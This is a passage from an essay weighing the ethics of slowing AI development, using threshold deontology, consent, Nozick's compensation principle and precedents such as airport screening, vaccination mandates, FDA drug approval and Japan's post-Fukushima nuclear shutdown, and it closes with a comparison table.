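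Larry Alexander attacked this view in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). He asked why, if we may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives, we may not do so to save 999. He also pointed out that, with a threshold of 1,000 and 999 people in danger, someone could make the torture permissible by endangering one more person and then rescuing all 1,000. According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), his basic worry is that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added only to save the theory from its worst counterexamples.

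Defenders answer that we can be sure a hundred lives are too few and a billion are enough without knowing where the change comes, just as we know that a million grains of sand make a heap and three don't. They can also replace the single threshold with a sliding scale, on which a more serious infringement needs a greater benefit. Taking $200 from a subscriber might then require only a small benefit, and taking a patient's last chance of survival a very large one. To handle the case of the extra person in danger, they can refuse to count anyone we endangered on purpose to reach the threshold.

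The point about heaps is a good reply if the case is far from the threshold, but the worked example may be close to it. The catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and the delay has a 2% chance of preventing it. In expectation, the delay saves 162 million lives and leads to up to 56 million deaths, a ratio of about three to one. A threshold deontologist who demands ten lives saved for every life taken would reject it. To meet that standard, the delay would have to save 560 million lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk by about 7 percentage points instead of 2. The threshold has to take probability into account. Otherwise, the size of the catastrophe would justify even a restriction that did almost nothing to prevent it.

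If AI would have saved only 3% of those who die during the three years, instead of 30%, about 5.6 million lives would be lost to the delay and the ratio would be 29 to one. The threshold deontologist could accept that delay. But they would still reject a restriction that let patients die to prevent the sort of attack Amodei fears within a year, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, unless the restriction would also save far more lives than were lost because of it.

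## Consent and compensation

The hiker in Feinberg's example couldn't ask the cabin's owner for permission, so he broke in and probably owed the owner compensation afterwards. Governments could ask the woman with cancer whether they may slow AI, and she would probably say no. They could also ask everyone else whether AI companies may put their lives at risk, and many people would refuse.

### A veto for everyone

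If nobody may impose a risk or a cost on another person without that person's agreement, a single objector could stop a company from training a dangerous model, and the cancer patient could stop a government from limiting the training. The rule would then forbid both the training and the limits, so it doesn't settle whether training should go ahead when people disagree.

Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds the same problem in ordinary life. If drivers needed everyone's consent, any resident could keep all the others off the roads, and people would block one another, creating "a society of stalemates". An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would have the same result, because every car slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die.

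Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two solutions, which are to count only risks above some threshold as rights violations or to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. It finds serious practical difficulties with both and concludes that a right against risk probably can't be defended unless someone explains where the threshold lies. Nozick couldn't find a principled threshold in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding anything above a fixed value. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death comes to one cent by this measure, but people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates those rights.

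### Consent that nobody gave

Most of us would let a surgeon operate on an unconscious accident victim, because the victim would presumably agree. Some philosophers extend this idea, called hypothetical consent, to whole societies. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their future society without knowing what position they would have in it or how likely each position was. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi assumed they would know the odds, so that if a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each person has a 20% chance of being one. Harsanyi thought they would choose the society with the highest expected well-being.

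Harsanyi's version leads back to the break-even calculation. In the earlier example of a three-year delay, the average person's chance of survival fell by 0.7 percentage points because of late cures and rose by 2 points because of added safety, so people who didn't know who they would be should agree to the delay. Rawls's version is harder to apply because the worst position is about equally bad either way. A child may die in a catastrophe if AI proceeds at full speed, or of a disease that AI would have cured if it is slowed down. Hansson doubts that either thought experiment helps with real risks, because facing them is very different from not knowing one's place in society.

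Hypothetical consent has two further weaknesses. The surgeon relies on it because the accident victim can't answer, but the woman with cancer can answer, and if she refuses, it makes little sense to tell her she would have agreed. Also, if people would accept a policy because it improves their chances of survival, the better chances seem to justify the policy without any need for hypothetical consent.

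Hypothetical consent may not extend to foreigners at all. *Risk, Consent, and Externalities* argues that we can infer it only among people who share an adequate basic structure, Rawls's term for a society's main institutions. A farmer in a country without an AI industry has no vote in American elections and no claim on American welfare programmes. If the United States slows AI and his income grows more slowly as a result, it can't easily claim that he would have agreed to the slowdown. American companies can't claim that he would have agreed to the danger from AI either.

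### Votes and polls

An elected legislature can bind people who disagree with it. The patient can campaign against a slowdown, vote, go to court and seek repeal, although repeal might come too late for her. A law from such a legislature probably has the best authority a restriction can have within one country. Companies don't have that authority, whether they privately agree on a restriction or one of them decides, on everyone's behalf, to accept a chance of killing people.

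Opinion polls have much less authority than votes. A random sample of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, is precise enough to show legislators what most voters say they want, but their answers depend on the question. "Should companies develop AI more slowly to make it safer?" mentions only a benefit. Fewer people would probably say yes to a question that mentions a drawback, such as "Should the government slow AI if new cancer drugs would then arrive a year later?" More might say yes if the question mentioned human extinction.

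Even if 70% of respondents support a slowdown, the other 30% haven't consented to it. Respondents in one country also can't consent for people in another. Pollsters usually ask about ready-made proposals, but the people affected might prefer an option they weren't offered, such as a slowdown combined with more money for drug trials.

### Hansson's fair system

Hansson prefers to start from a right not to be exposed to risk and then ask when other considerations override it. He thinks we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits her. For example, drivers may put each other at risk because each benefits from being allowed to drive. In modern life, people also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Hansson adds that a fair system can be required to remove, or compensate for, inequalities caused by disease and disability.

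AI development doesn't currently meet this condition. The farmer bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company but gets much less of the benefit, and he can't impose a similar risk on people in California in return. The balance would look better if he could count on receiving cheap medicines developed with AI.

A slowdown comes closer, because everyone gets some protection from it. But the woman with cancer gives up the most and may not live long enough to benefit much. Nozick noticed a similar problem with a proposal by Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. A child who dies from such a risk never gets the chance to impose any. If Hansson is right about disease, a fair system would have to do something for the patient in return.

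### Boarding the aeroplane

Tristan Harris asks people whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that everyone on board would die. The question is based on surveys of AI researchers, roughly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The other half gave lower figures, so the surveys don't establish that the true probability is 10%. Aircraft engineers can also test their wings, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence to test. Still, few people would board a plane if half its engineers were this worried about it.

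Some critics reply that it depends where the plane is going. Hardly anyone would accept a 10% chance of death for a holiday, but more people might accept it to reach a country without disease, war or poverty. The plane may also land safely somewhere ordinary. Suppose a healthy traveller has 40 years left, the flight has a 10% chance of crashing, and there is a probability *q* that passengers who survive will gain another 20 years. Boarding raises the traveller's life expectancy if

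0.9 × (40 + 20*q*) > 40

which requires *q* to be above 22%. The woman with cancer has only three years left, so for her the condition is

0.9 × (3 + 20*q*) > 3

and *q* needs to be only 1.7%. Staying behind will soon kill her, so a small chance of a cure is enough.

Harris's question also leaves out the option of taking a later flight. A slowdown would give the engineers a few more years to work on the plane rather than ground it permanently. Most healthy passengers could wait that long, but the patient could not.

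Airline passengers can each decide whether to fly, but a decision about AI applies to everyone. If development goes ahead, people who would have refused the risk are exposed to it, and if it is stopped, patients who would have accepted the risk lose the chance to benefit. Harris's question about boarding the plane helps explain why people resent having the risk forced on them. But a government can't settle the matter by asking whether a typical person would board, because a patient and a healthy traveller can reasonably disagree.

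### The epileptic driver

If consent is impossible, perhaps the people who gain from a restriction should pay those who lose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If we forbid it, we make ourselves safer, but in a society that depends on cars he will have to hire a chauffeur or take taxis. We can't tell in advance which drivers would turn out to be harmless, and Nozick asks why this man should "bear the full burden of our inability". Under his principle of compensation, if we forbid people to do something that only might harm others, we must compensate them for any disadvantage this causes.

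The compensation principle doesn't cover everyone who loses something. If you stop a man from playing Russian roulette on you, you owe him nothing. Residents who forbid a factory owner to use a dangerous process also owe him nothing if he can still make a profit in other ways, even if that process was his most profitable one, because Nozick counts people as disadvantaged only if they end up worse off than is normal. But if the process was the only way he could earn a living, perhaps the residents should compensate him.

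People also can't demand the highest price they might get for giving up a risky activity. We owe the driver the cost of getting around without a car, not whatever frightened neighbours would pay to keep him off the road. Nozick compares demanding that price to blackmail, because if I pay you not to harm me, I am no better off than if you had never had anything to do with me.

Nozick argues that we may have a right to forbid the driving only if we compensate the driver. This is his answer to the objection that we either have the right and owe nothing, or lack it and should not forbid the driving at all. He developed the idea in an argument that a minimal state could be legitimate. Warren (2026) contends in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that this argument fails at every step. A government that is legitimate for some other reason could still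 adopt the compensation principle.

### Whom an AI restriction disadvantages

If a law stopped a big AI company such as OpenAI from training its next model, the company could still sell its current ones, so under Nozick's principle the public would owe it no compensation. The public might owe compensation to a small firm that lost its entire business.

The clearest case for compensation would be someone who uses AI to do what others can do without it. Suppose a blind man relies on a frontier model to read his letters and find his way around, and a new law forces the company to withdraw it. He is much like the epileptic driver, and the government should let him keep the model or pay for an assistant.

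The woman with cancer fits the principle less well. Nobody forbids her to do anything, and nobody else has the drug either, since it doesn't exist yet, so strictly speaking Nozick's principle doesn't entitle her to compensation. But the reason behind the principle still applies to her. Restricting the AI makes other people safer and leaves her worse off, because nobody can tell in advance whether the AI would have been harmless. That seems a good reason to extend the principle to patients.

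To see what this might cost, suppose a country of 100 million people slows AI, and 100,000 patients each lose a 30-point chance of survival. At $10 million a life, each patient's loss is worth

0.30 × $10 million = $3 million

and the total is $300 billion, or $3,000 for every person in the country. If the slowdown lowers each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, that safety is worth $10,000 to each of them. They could pay the $3,000 and still be better off. If it lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, the safety is worth $1,000, and they couldn't compensate the patients without losing more than they gained. Nozick says that such a prohibition should not be imposed. This resembles the Kaldor–Hicks test, except that the winners actually have to pay.

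Funding compensation could also be a burden. $3,000 is a lot for a poor household, so the government would have to collect more from the rich. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that the people who fund compensation can also object if it costs them too much. He was writing about risky activities, where unaffordable compensation is a reason to forbid the activity. The same reasoning counts against a restriction if compensating people for it is unaffordable.

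The developers would owe far more if they had to compensate everyone they put at risk. A project with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone imposes a loss worth $10,000 on each of eight billion people, or $80 trillion altogether, which no company could pay. So a rule requiring anyone who imposes a large cost or risk to pay in advance would be much harder on unrestricted AI than on a moderately effective slowdown.

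### Compensation other than cash

Money is a poor substitute for a medicine that a patient needs. Nozick suggests that airlines or airports might first pay to soundproof nearby houses against aircraft noise, then compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. A government could similarly begin by reducing the harm an AI slowdown does to patients.

The government could exempt medical research, as Newton asked. But a model skilled enough to design vaccines might also help someone design a virus, so the research that patients most want exempted may be some of the most dangerous. The government could instead let vetted scientists use a restricted model inside a secure laboratory. That would preserve many of the benefits if the model already exists, but it wouldn't help if the law had stopped anyone from training it.

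Another measure is to pay for slower routes to the same cures. Under the slowdown, the drug for the woman with cancer arrives about a year too late. Extra trial sites, more specialised software and factories built before the trials ended might save thirteen months, in which case she would live. Of all these measures, this one comes closest to giving her back what she lost, but it is unreliable because research often fails. The funding would also need to start at about the same time as the slowdown, because if a government waited until patients were dying, it would be too late to help many of them.

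Subsidising treatments that already exist would be more certain to save lives. About five million children a year die before the age of five, many of them from illnesses that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If such treatments could save a life for $10,000, governments could spend $10 billion to save a million people, as many as would die in a delay that led to a million deaths. But most of the people saved would not be the patients who were waiting for AI's cures. The woman with cancer could fairly say that saving a child in another country, however good, does nothing to compensate her. The policy makes sense if the goal is to minimise deaths, but much less sense if the government owes her compensation.

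Subsidies could also help people with smaller losses. A school or small firm that lost access to a frontier model could receive a discounted subscription to a permitted one. Providing these discounts would probably cost less than assessing how much cash each deserved.

General taxation is a fair way to pay for compensation because nearly everyone gains some safety, but some companies would gain much more than others. If a freeze on new models protected the market leaders from competition, a levy on their extra profits could fund drug trials and weaken their incentive to lobby for restrictions that mainly hurt their rivals. An international treaty could also include a fund, paid for by richer members, for countries that lose income and had little say in the agreement. Without one, people in those countries would depend on the generosity of governments they can't vote out.

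### Patients who will die anyway

Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Debris from an aeroplane hits him and he loses an arm. Ten million people live under such paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The government could pay each victim $500,000 after the accident, or pay everyone under the paths 50 cents beforehand and give victims nothing more. With ten accidents, either policy would cost $5 million.

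Someone who judges the schemes only by people's prospects in advance has no reason to prefer the first, and should choose the second if its advance payment rises to a dollar. Endörfer finds this callous. Once Jeb has lost his arm, we can't tell him that he already had his 50 cents. A contractualist might reply that we'd still have a duty to help him. But if that only means stopping the bleeding and driving him to hospital, he remains far worse off than he needs to be, since everyone else could easily provide the $500,000.

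Endörfer is right about Jeb, who can use $500,000 after the accident to buy an artificial arm and replace his lost earnings. But a patient who has died can't use the money, and while payments to her family may help them a great deal, they don't make up for her own loss. Nozick suggests that if death can't be compensated, the next best option may be to pay everyone who bears the risk of it. He adds that if the government promises a sum to the estate of anyone killed, people can sell the right to that sum to a company while they are alive.

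Paying in advance also avoids having to determine whose deaths the slowdown caused. In the country of 100 million, about 30,000 of the 100,000 patients would die because of the slowdown, and no doctor could say which ones. Giving $10 million to each of those 30,000 patients' families would cost $300 billion, the same as giving $3 million to every patient at the start. With $3 million, the woman could stop working, pay for better care and provide for her children.

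She might still say that she wouldn't give up 30 percentage points of her chance of survival for any amount of money. The $10 million figure is unreliable for a risk this large, and most people would want far more per point. Nozick's definition, which Endörfer quotes, says that full compensation leaves someone no worse off than they would otherwise have been. If no sum could do that for her, a rule that allows only fully compensated losses would forbid the slowdown. But it would also forbid building AI that might kill people who wouldn't accept money for that risk, so supporters of faster development can't use the rule to defend their position.

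Endörfer allows an exception to the compensation requirement. Ambulances that speed through red lights sometimes kill people, and nothing can compensate the dead, but more people would die if ambulances had to wait. Since the deaths on each side are equally bad, he thinks contractualists can choose the option with fewer deaths. An AI slowdown that prevents more deaths than it causes could be justified in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though. Over enough years, we can be nearly certain that fast ambulances will save more people than they kill, but the catastrophe may never happen even without a slowdown. Patients who die because of the slowdown could therefore die for a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary.

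## Airport security and other burdens already accepted

Endörfer's ambulances endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. Airport security is a more familiar example for supporters of AI restrictions. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), Nguyen McNeill (2026), told Congress that the agency screened 906.7 million passengers and 2.1 billion carry-on bags at American airports in 2025. Nearly all of those passengers were innocent, and most put up with queuing, unpacking their laptops and being searched by a stranger, though the agency didn't ask for their consent.

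The danger from terrorism is also small compared with the risks discussed in the AI debate. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, estimate that since 2001 a passenger's chance of being killed by terrorists on a single flight, anywhere in the world, has been one in 110 million. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 works out to about one in 20,000 per person per year, which equals the terrorism risk of more than 5,000 flights. Supporters of AI restrictions argue that if governments may burden hundreds of millions of innocent people to reduce the smaller danger, they may also burden innocent people to reduce the larger one. Flying would probably be more dangerous without passenger screening, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, but the AI risk would remain larger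 even after a large correction.

This is an argument from precedent, in which someone claims that people should accept a new burden because it resembles, in the ways that matter, one they already accept. The argument fails if the two burdens differ in some important way. It also fails if the old burden was never justified, which is a serious possibility for airport security.

### What screening costs

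The TSA has asked Congress for $11.7 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Norris's *TSA Warns Shutdown Has Pushed Agency to “Damage Control Mode”*. That is about $13 for each passenger it screened in 2025, although the budget pays for more than checkpoints. Passengers cover part of the cost through a security fee on their tickets, but Congress diverts about $1.6 billion of that money each year from security to deficit reduction, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report*.

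TSA reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 President's Budget Request* (2023) that 99.4% of passengers had waited less than half an hour. If the share was the same in 2025, about 5.4 million passengers waited at least that long. Lines grew in March 2026, when a funding dispute in Congress had left screeners without pay for 40 days, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

Suppose that screening takes 15 minutes of the average passenger's time. The total for 2025 is then

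906.7 million × 0.25 hours ≈ 227 million hours

or about 650 times the 40 years that an average person has left to live. A regulator who simply added up hours would consider this as bad as killing 650 people. Hardly anyone would agree, for the same reason that the television viewers couldn't outweigh Jones's electric shocks. Almost no traveller loses more than a small part of a day.

But screening may also have led to some deaths. Before September 2001, American airports screened only 5% of checked bags, and Congress then required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. Airports started on different dates. New York's Kennedy airport began in October 2002, for example, while Atlanta began at about the end of the year. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compared airports that had started with those that had not, much as the studies of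 Italy's ChatGPT ban compared Italy with other European countries.

Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers who began their journey at an airport by about 6%, and by about 9% at the fifty busiest airports. It had no clear effect on the number of connecting passengers, who used the same airports and often the same flights but did not have their bags screened there. This makes it less likely that the airports lost passengers for some other reason at the same time. On trips of under 500 miles from the busiest airports, screening reduced passenger numbers by about 16%, which suggests that many people drove instead.

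A 6% fall is about what economists would expect from the extra waiting. A typical one-way journey cost about $330, counting the traveller's time at $25 an hour. Half an hour of extra waiting added $12.50, or 3.8%. Earlier research had found that a 1% increase in price reduces air travel by at least 1.6%, which would predict a fall of about 6%.

Driving is much more dangerous than flying, so Blalock and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. They put the number of abandoned air trips at 3.2 million, with an average of 2.7 flights each. From their own research on road deaths after the 2001 attacks, they took a figure of 15 extra deaths for every million fewer passengers boarding a plane. This gives

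3.2 × 2.7 × 15 ≈ 130 deaths

or 129 by their count. They applied the 6% fall to all of the quarter's passengers, although more than 150 airports had not begun screening bags by 19 November. The estimate is therefore closer to the toll of one full quarter of screening than to a count of people who died in late 2002. The figure of 15 deaths also comes from a period when many people were afraid to fly. Daniel Simon, one of the three, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that they couldn't separate the effect of fear after the attacks from the effect of security delays.

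People who criticise airport security often use a larger number. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay that puts the toll at 500 or more road deaths a year. That is roughly four times the quarterly estimate of 129, but Blalock and colleagues never claimed that the effect lasted a year. By early 2003 every airport was screening bags, so they had no unscreened airports for comparison, and they expected passengers to return as screening got faster. Their later study, *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009), attributes 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in total, to travellers' response to the attacks. Fear of flying probably accounts for many of those deaths, so the total does not measure deaths caused by screening.

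Even 129 deaths complicate the argument from precedent, because they suggest that a precaution that seems to take only minutes can also cause deaths that most people don't notice. Some of the dead presumably chose to drive and knew that driving had risks. Others may have been in cars that those drivers hit. Those people are more like the woman with cancer, because someone else's precaution endangered them and they had no say in it.

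### What screening achieves

Mueller and Stewart's method in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* needs just four numbers: the damage a successful attack would do, the likelihood of an attack, how much a security measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. Supporters of AI restrictions use the same break-even reasoning, but they count lives instead of money.

In their 2018 study, Stewart and Mueller estimated the chance of success for a terrorist who tries to carry a bomb onto an American airliner. They listed 18 obstacles, including police work, checkpoints, other passengers and the chance that the bomb won't explode. If the obstacles work independently, the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each one. With all 18 in place, it is about 7%. Without checkpoints and document checks, it would rise by only 3.5 percentage points, to a little over 10%, because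 the other obstacles would still stop most attempts.

These checks cost $3.5 billion a year at the time. Stewart and Mueller assigned half of that to preventing hijackings and half of the remainder to deterring bombers, which left about $900 million for stopping those who try anyway. They assumed that a successful bombing does $25 billion of damage and that there are 0.15 attempts a year, or one every six or seven years. Each dollar then buys a benefit of

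0.15 × 0.035 × $25 billion / $900 million ≈ $0.15

To break even, the checkpoints would have to face about one attempt a year or, equivalently, stop one $25 billion attack every 28 years that every other obstacle would have missed. Stewart and Mueller think some caution is reasonable when the numbers are uncertain, so they would accept a measure that returned a third of its cost. The checkpoints return less than that, and armed air marshals return only two cents on the dollar.

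Many of these inputs are judgements. Stewart and Mueller turned verbal estimates such as "probably not" into probabilities and gave checkpoints a 30% chance of stopping a bomber. A former chief risk officer of the TSA put the chance at 75–85%. At 80%, the same arithmetic gives a return of about 35 cents per dollar, which is just acceptable by their standard but still a loss. Stewart and Mueller also leave out passengers' time. At $25 an hour, the 227 million hours in the earlier example would be worth $5.7 billion, more than the checkpoints' entire budget in the study.

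The best defence of screening is that it deters people who would otherwise attempt attacks. Nobody has attempted to bomb an airliner from inside the United States for decades, and checkpoints may be one reason. If so, the low number of attempts is a poor guide to how many there would be without screening. The TSA has not been able to say how large this effect is. In the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough*, Mueller writes that Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, faulted the agency in 2017 for having no coherent way to analyse the cost and effectiveness of its measures, and in particular for failing to assess deterrence.

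A traveller can also ask whether screening is worthwhile for her alone. If she has 40 years left to live, 15 minutes is about one part in 1.4 million of that time. If she cares only about how long she lives, and counts time in a queue as time lost, she should accept screening only if it lowers her risk of dying on that flight by at least one in 1.4 million. The present risk from terrorism is one in 110 million, so without screening that risk would have to be about 80 times as high, which is possible. A government has reasons for screening that a single traveller doesn't, because an attack can also kill people on the ground and do enormous economic damage, as in 2001.

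Covert tests provide more direct evidence, most of it discouraging. Testers working for the Government Accountability Office tried to smuggle bombs through checkpoints, which "often failed" to detect them, according to a review that Stewart and Mueller cite. More recently, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, sent in undercover teams with simulated weapons and explosives. CBS News reported that they found serious vulnerabilities nationwide, though it gave no failure rate. Testers who know the system have a better chance than most terrorists, and screening may deter people it wouldn't catch. Still, these failures weaken the case for using airport security as a model for AI policy.

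TSA PreCheck is one part of the system that seems to work well. Travellers who pass a voluntary background check can use a faster lane, so screeners can pay more attention to everyone else. Stewart and Mueller estimate that PreCheck improved security slightly, saved the TSA $110 million in a year and was worth up to $3 billion a year to passengers. Giving vetted scientists access to a restricted AI model would be similar, except that a careless or dishonest scientist might do far more damage than one passenger.

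### A rule that nobody knew how to end

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to the United States. Screeners started asking passengers to take off their shoes, and the federal government made this a general requirement in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport* (2025). The requirement lasted until 8 July 2025. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) said the change would shorten waiting times.

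The shoe rule had probably stopped being useful long before it ended. Many European countries never had one. In a 2018 model by Stewart and Mueller, the overall risk was essentially the same whether or not passengers took off their shoes. A model built on estimates can't prove that the rule was useless, but the TSA had nineteen years to produce better evidence and doesn't seem to have published any.

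Ending the shoes-off rule was no better justified than keeping it for so long. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) reported that the inspector general's covert tests found that scanners could not effectively check shoes while people were wearing them. The inspector general sent the homeland security secretary an urgent warning. The department then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so the agency that had to fix the problem couldn't read about it. In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, demanded that passengers take off their shoes again. According to The Indian Express' *US Airport Security*, passengers still didn't have to by September, and the government was reportedly considering whether to relax the limit on carrying water, which dates from a plot that British police foiled in 2006.

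The shoe rule may have lasted too long or ended too soon, and the public can't tell which because the test results are secret. The government never said in advance what evidence would end it. An AI restriction without such a condition could go wrong in the same ways. Keeping a shoe rule ten years too long wastes a few minutes of each traveller's time a year, but if a halt on AI lasts ten years too long, people may die of diseases that AI could have cured in that time.

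### Vaccination and quarantine

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said a childhood vaccination had made him very ill, refused, and the city fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine, seven to two, even though Jacobson might never have infected anyone. The Court held that liberty does not free people from every restraint, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic.

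The Court also said that officials may not act arbitrarily or go far beyond what public safety reasonably requires, and that the measure must have a real connection with public health. It added that forcing vaccination on an adult whose health made it dangerous would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", and indicated that courts could protect such a person.

That exception is the part of the judgment that best fits the woman with cancer. A slowdown affects most people about as mildly as a vaccination, but she may die because of it. Her lawyer could argue that it would be cruel to apply an otherwise fair rule to her. But exempting her would be riskier than excusing a few people from vaccination, which leaves a city almost as safe. If a government let companies train a dangerous model so that she could have her drug, it would expose everyone else to the danger it wanted to prevent.

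In 1900 San Francisco responded to plague by sealing off Chinatown, drawing the boundary to confine Chinese residents but leave out nearby white-owned buildings. A federal court ended the quarantine in *Jew Ho v. Williamson*. The judge objected to the discrimination and added that shutting thousands of people in together was likely to spread the disease. Judges could apply the same reasoning to an AI restriction that burdened foreigners and spared equally dangerous projects at home.

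In both cities the disease was already killing people, and doctors could count the deaths. The case that AI could cause a catastrophe rests on arguments, forecasts and much smaller incidents. The danger may still be real, but *Jacobson* is a weaker precedent for AI restrictions than for measures against an outbreak already under way.

### Drug approval and deaths that nobody sees

Governments already delay medicines for safety. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, and patients may die while the agency decides.

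The most famous success of the FDA's drug review came in 1960 and 1961, when the reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide and kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. The drug, already on sale in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. If Kelsey had approved it, the American victims would have been identifiable.

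Patients who die because a drug is approved late are much harder to identify than patients harmed by a bad drug. Their death certificates list the disease as the cause, and their families may never learn that a drug was under review. Regulators therefore get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, and may become more cautious than patients would want.

Economists have tried to count the invisible losses. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients' faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. For the harm, they looked at drugs that the FDA reviewed under the new system and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Even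 on extreme assumptions, these drugs cost about 56,000 years of life. The old pace had thus been too slow, by a margin of at least

140,000 − 56,000 = 84,000 life-years

The estimated gains are economic values converted into years, so they are not a count of patients who survived. They also reflect the effect of speeding up reviews rather than abolishing them, so someone could accept every number and still support Kelsey's decision to block thalidomide.

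Drug approval is a much better precedent for AI restrictions than airport security, because someone like the woman with cancer can die waiting for a drug to be approved. The government even withholds drugs that already exist, while an AI slowdown delays drugs that nobody has invented. Most people accept drug approval, which suggests they don't believe it is always wrong to let a patient wait for the sake of safety.

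AI restrictions have a stronger justification than FDA drug approval in one respect. The FDA mainly protects the people who would take the drug, and a dying patient might say that the risk is hers to accept, but she can't accept the risk of an AI catastrophe for eight billion other people. However, the FDA has advantages that AI regulators lack. It judges one product at a time on evidence from trials, works to a deadline, and can withdraw a bad drug after approving it. After an AI catastrophe, no regulator could withdraw the product and learn from the mistake. That is a reason for more caution before a release, but it doesn't give the regulator better evidence.

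### Japan without nuclear power

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan, which had been getting almost a third of its electricity from nuclear power, gradually shut down all its other reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, examined what this did to people's health. Prices rose by different amounts in different regions, by as much as 38% in some of them. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of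 the population. They compare this with about 1,230 deaths linked to the accident, mostly through the evacuation. If the rest of the country had suffered at the same rate, the toll from higher prices would have been

1,280 / 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths

People elsewhere may have responded differently, so this is only a rough guess. It also leaves out anyone who died from the extra air pollution.

The people who died had neither built the reactors nor decided to close them. This is the most useful of the precedents for critics of AI restrictions, because researchers have estimated that the precaution caused a large number of deaths. It also shows how indirectly a restriction can kill. Nobody who closed a reactor intended to leave pensioners in cold homes, and the link would have been very hard to establish without variation between regions.

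To judge the shutdown, we should compare the deaths from higher prices with the deaths it prevented, which depend on how likely another accident was. Comparing them with the evacuation deaths doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, because keeping the other reactors open wouldn't have saved the people who died in the evacuation. If another meltdown would have killed 10,000 people, the shutdown would have had to lower the chance of one by 46 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused, which is hard to believe. If a meltdown would have killed a million people, 0.46 points would have been enough. Critics can fairly say that no plausible nuclear accident would kill a million people, so the shutdown seems to have done more harm than good. Supporters of AI restrictions can reply that the same arithmetic favours caution when the accident might kill everyone.

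Japan also set no date for ending the shutdown. The first reactor to pass the new safety rules restarted in August 2015, and many others stayed closed for much longer.

### Two AI restrictions beside the precedents

The table compares the four precedents with two kinds of AI restriction: a hold of a few weeks on the release of a new model, and the halt of "potentially decades" in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted.

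| Measure | Burden on most people | Worst loss for one person | Can people opt out? | Evidence that the danger is real | Can it be reversed? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Minutes per trip, about $13 | Death on the road | Yes, by not flying | Past bombings and foiled plots | Rules yes, road deaths no | None; the shoe rule lasted 19 years |
| Vaccination and quarantine | An injection, or isolation at home | In rare cases, a fatal reaction | Jacobson could pay $5; people in quarantine can't leave | An outbreak under way | Quarantine yes, vaccination no | Usually the end of the outbreak |
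| Drug approval | Later access to new drugs | Death while waiting | Sometimes, by joining a trial | Thalidomide and other harmful drugs | A delay can end, deaths can't | A deadline for each decision |
| Japan's nuclear shutdown | Higher electricity bills | Death in a cold home | Hardly | The Fukushima accident | Reactors can restart | None |
| Short hold on an AI release | An older model for some weeks | A lost business, or a death if a treatment also comes late | Partly, by using other models | Forecasts and smaller incidents | Mostly | Weeks, if nobody extends it |
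| Decades-long AI halt | No more capable general AI | Death from a disease that AI would have cured | No | Forecasts and smaller incidents | The halt can end, the lost years can't return | None fixed |

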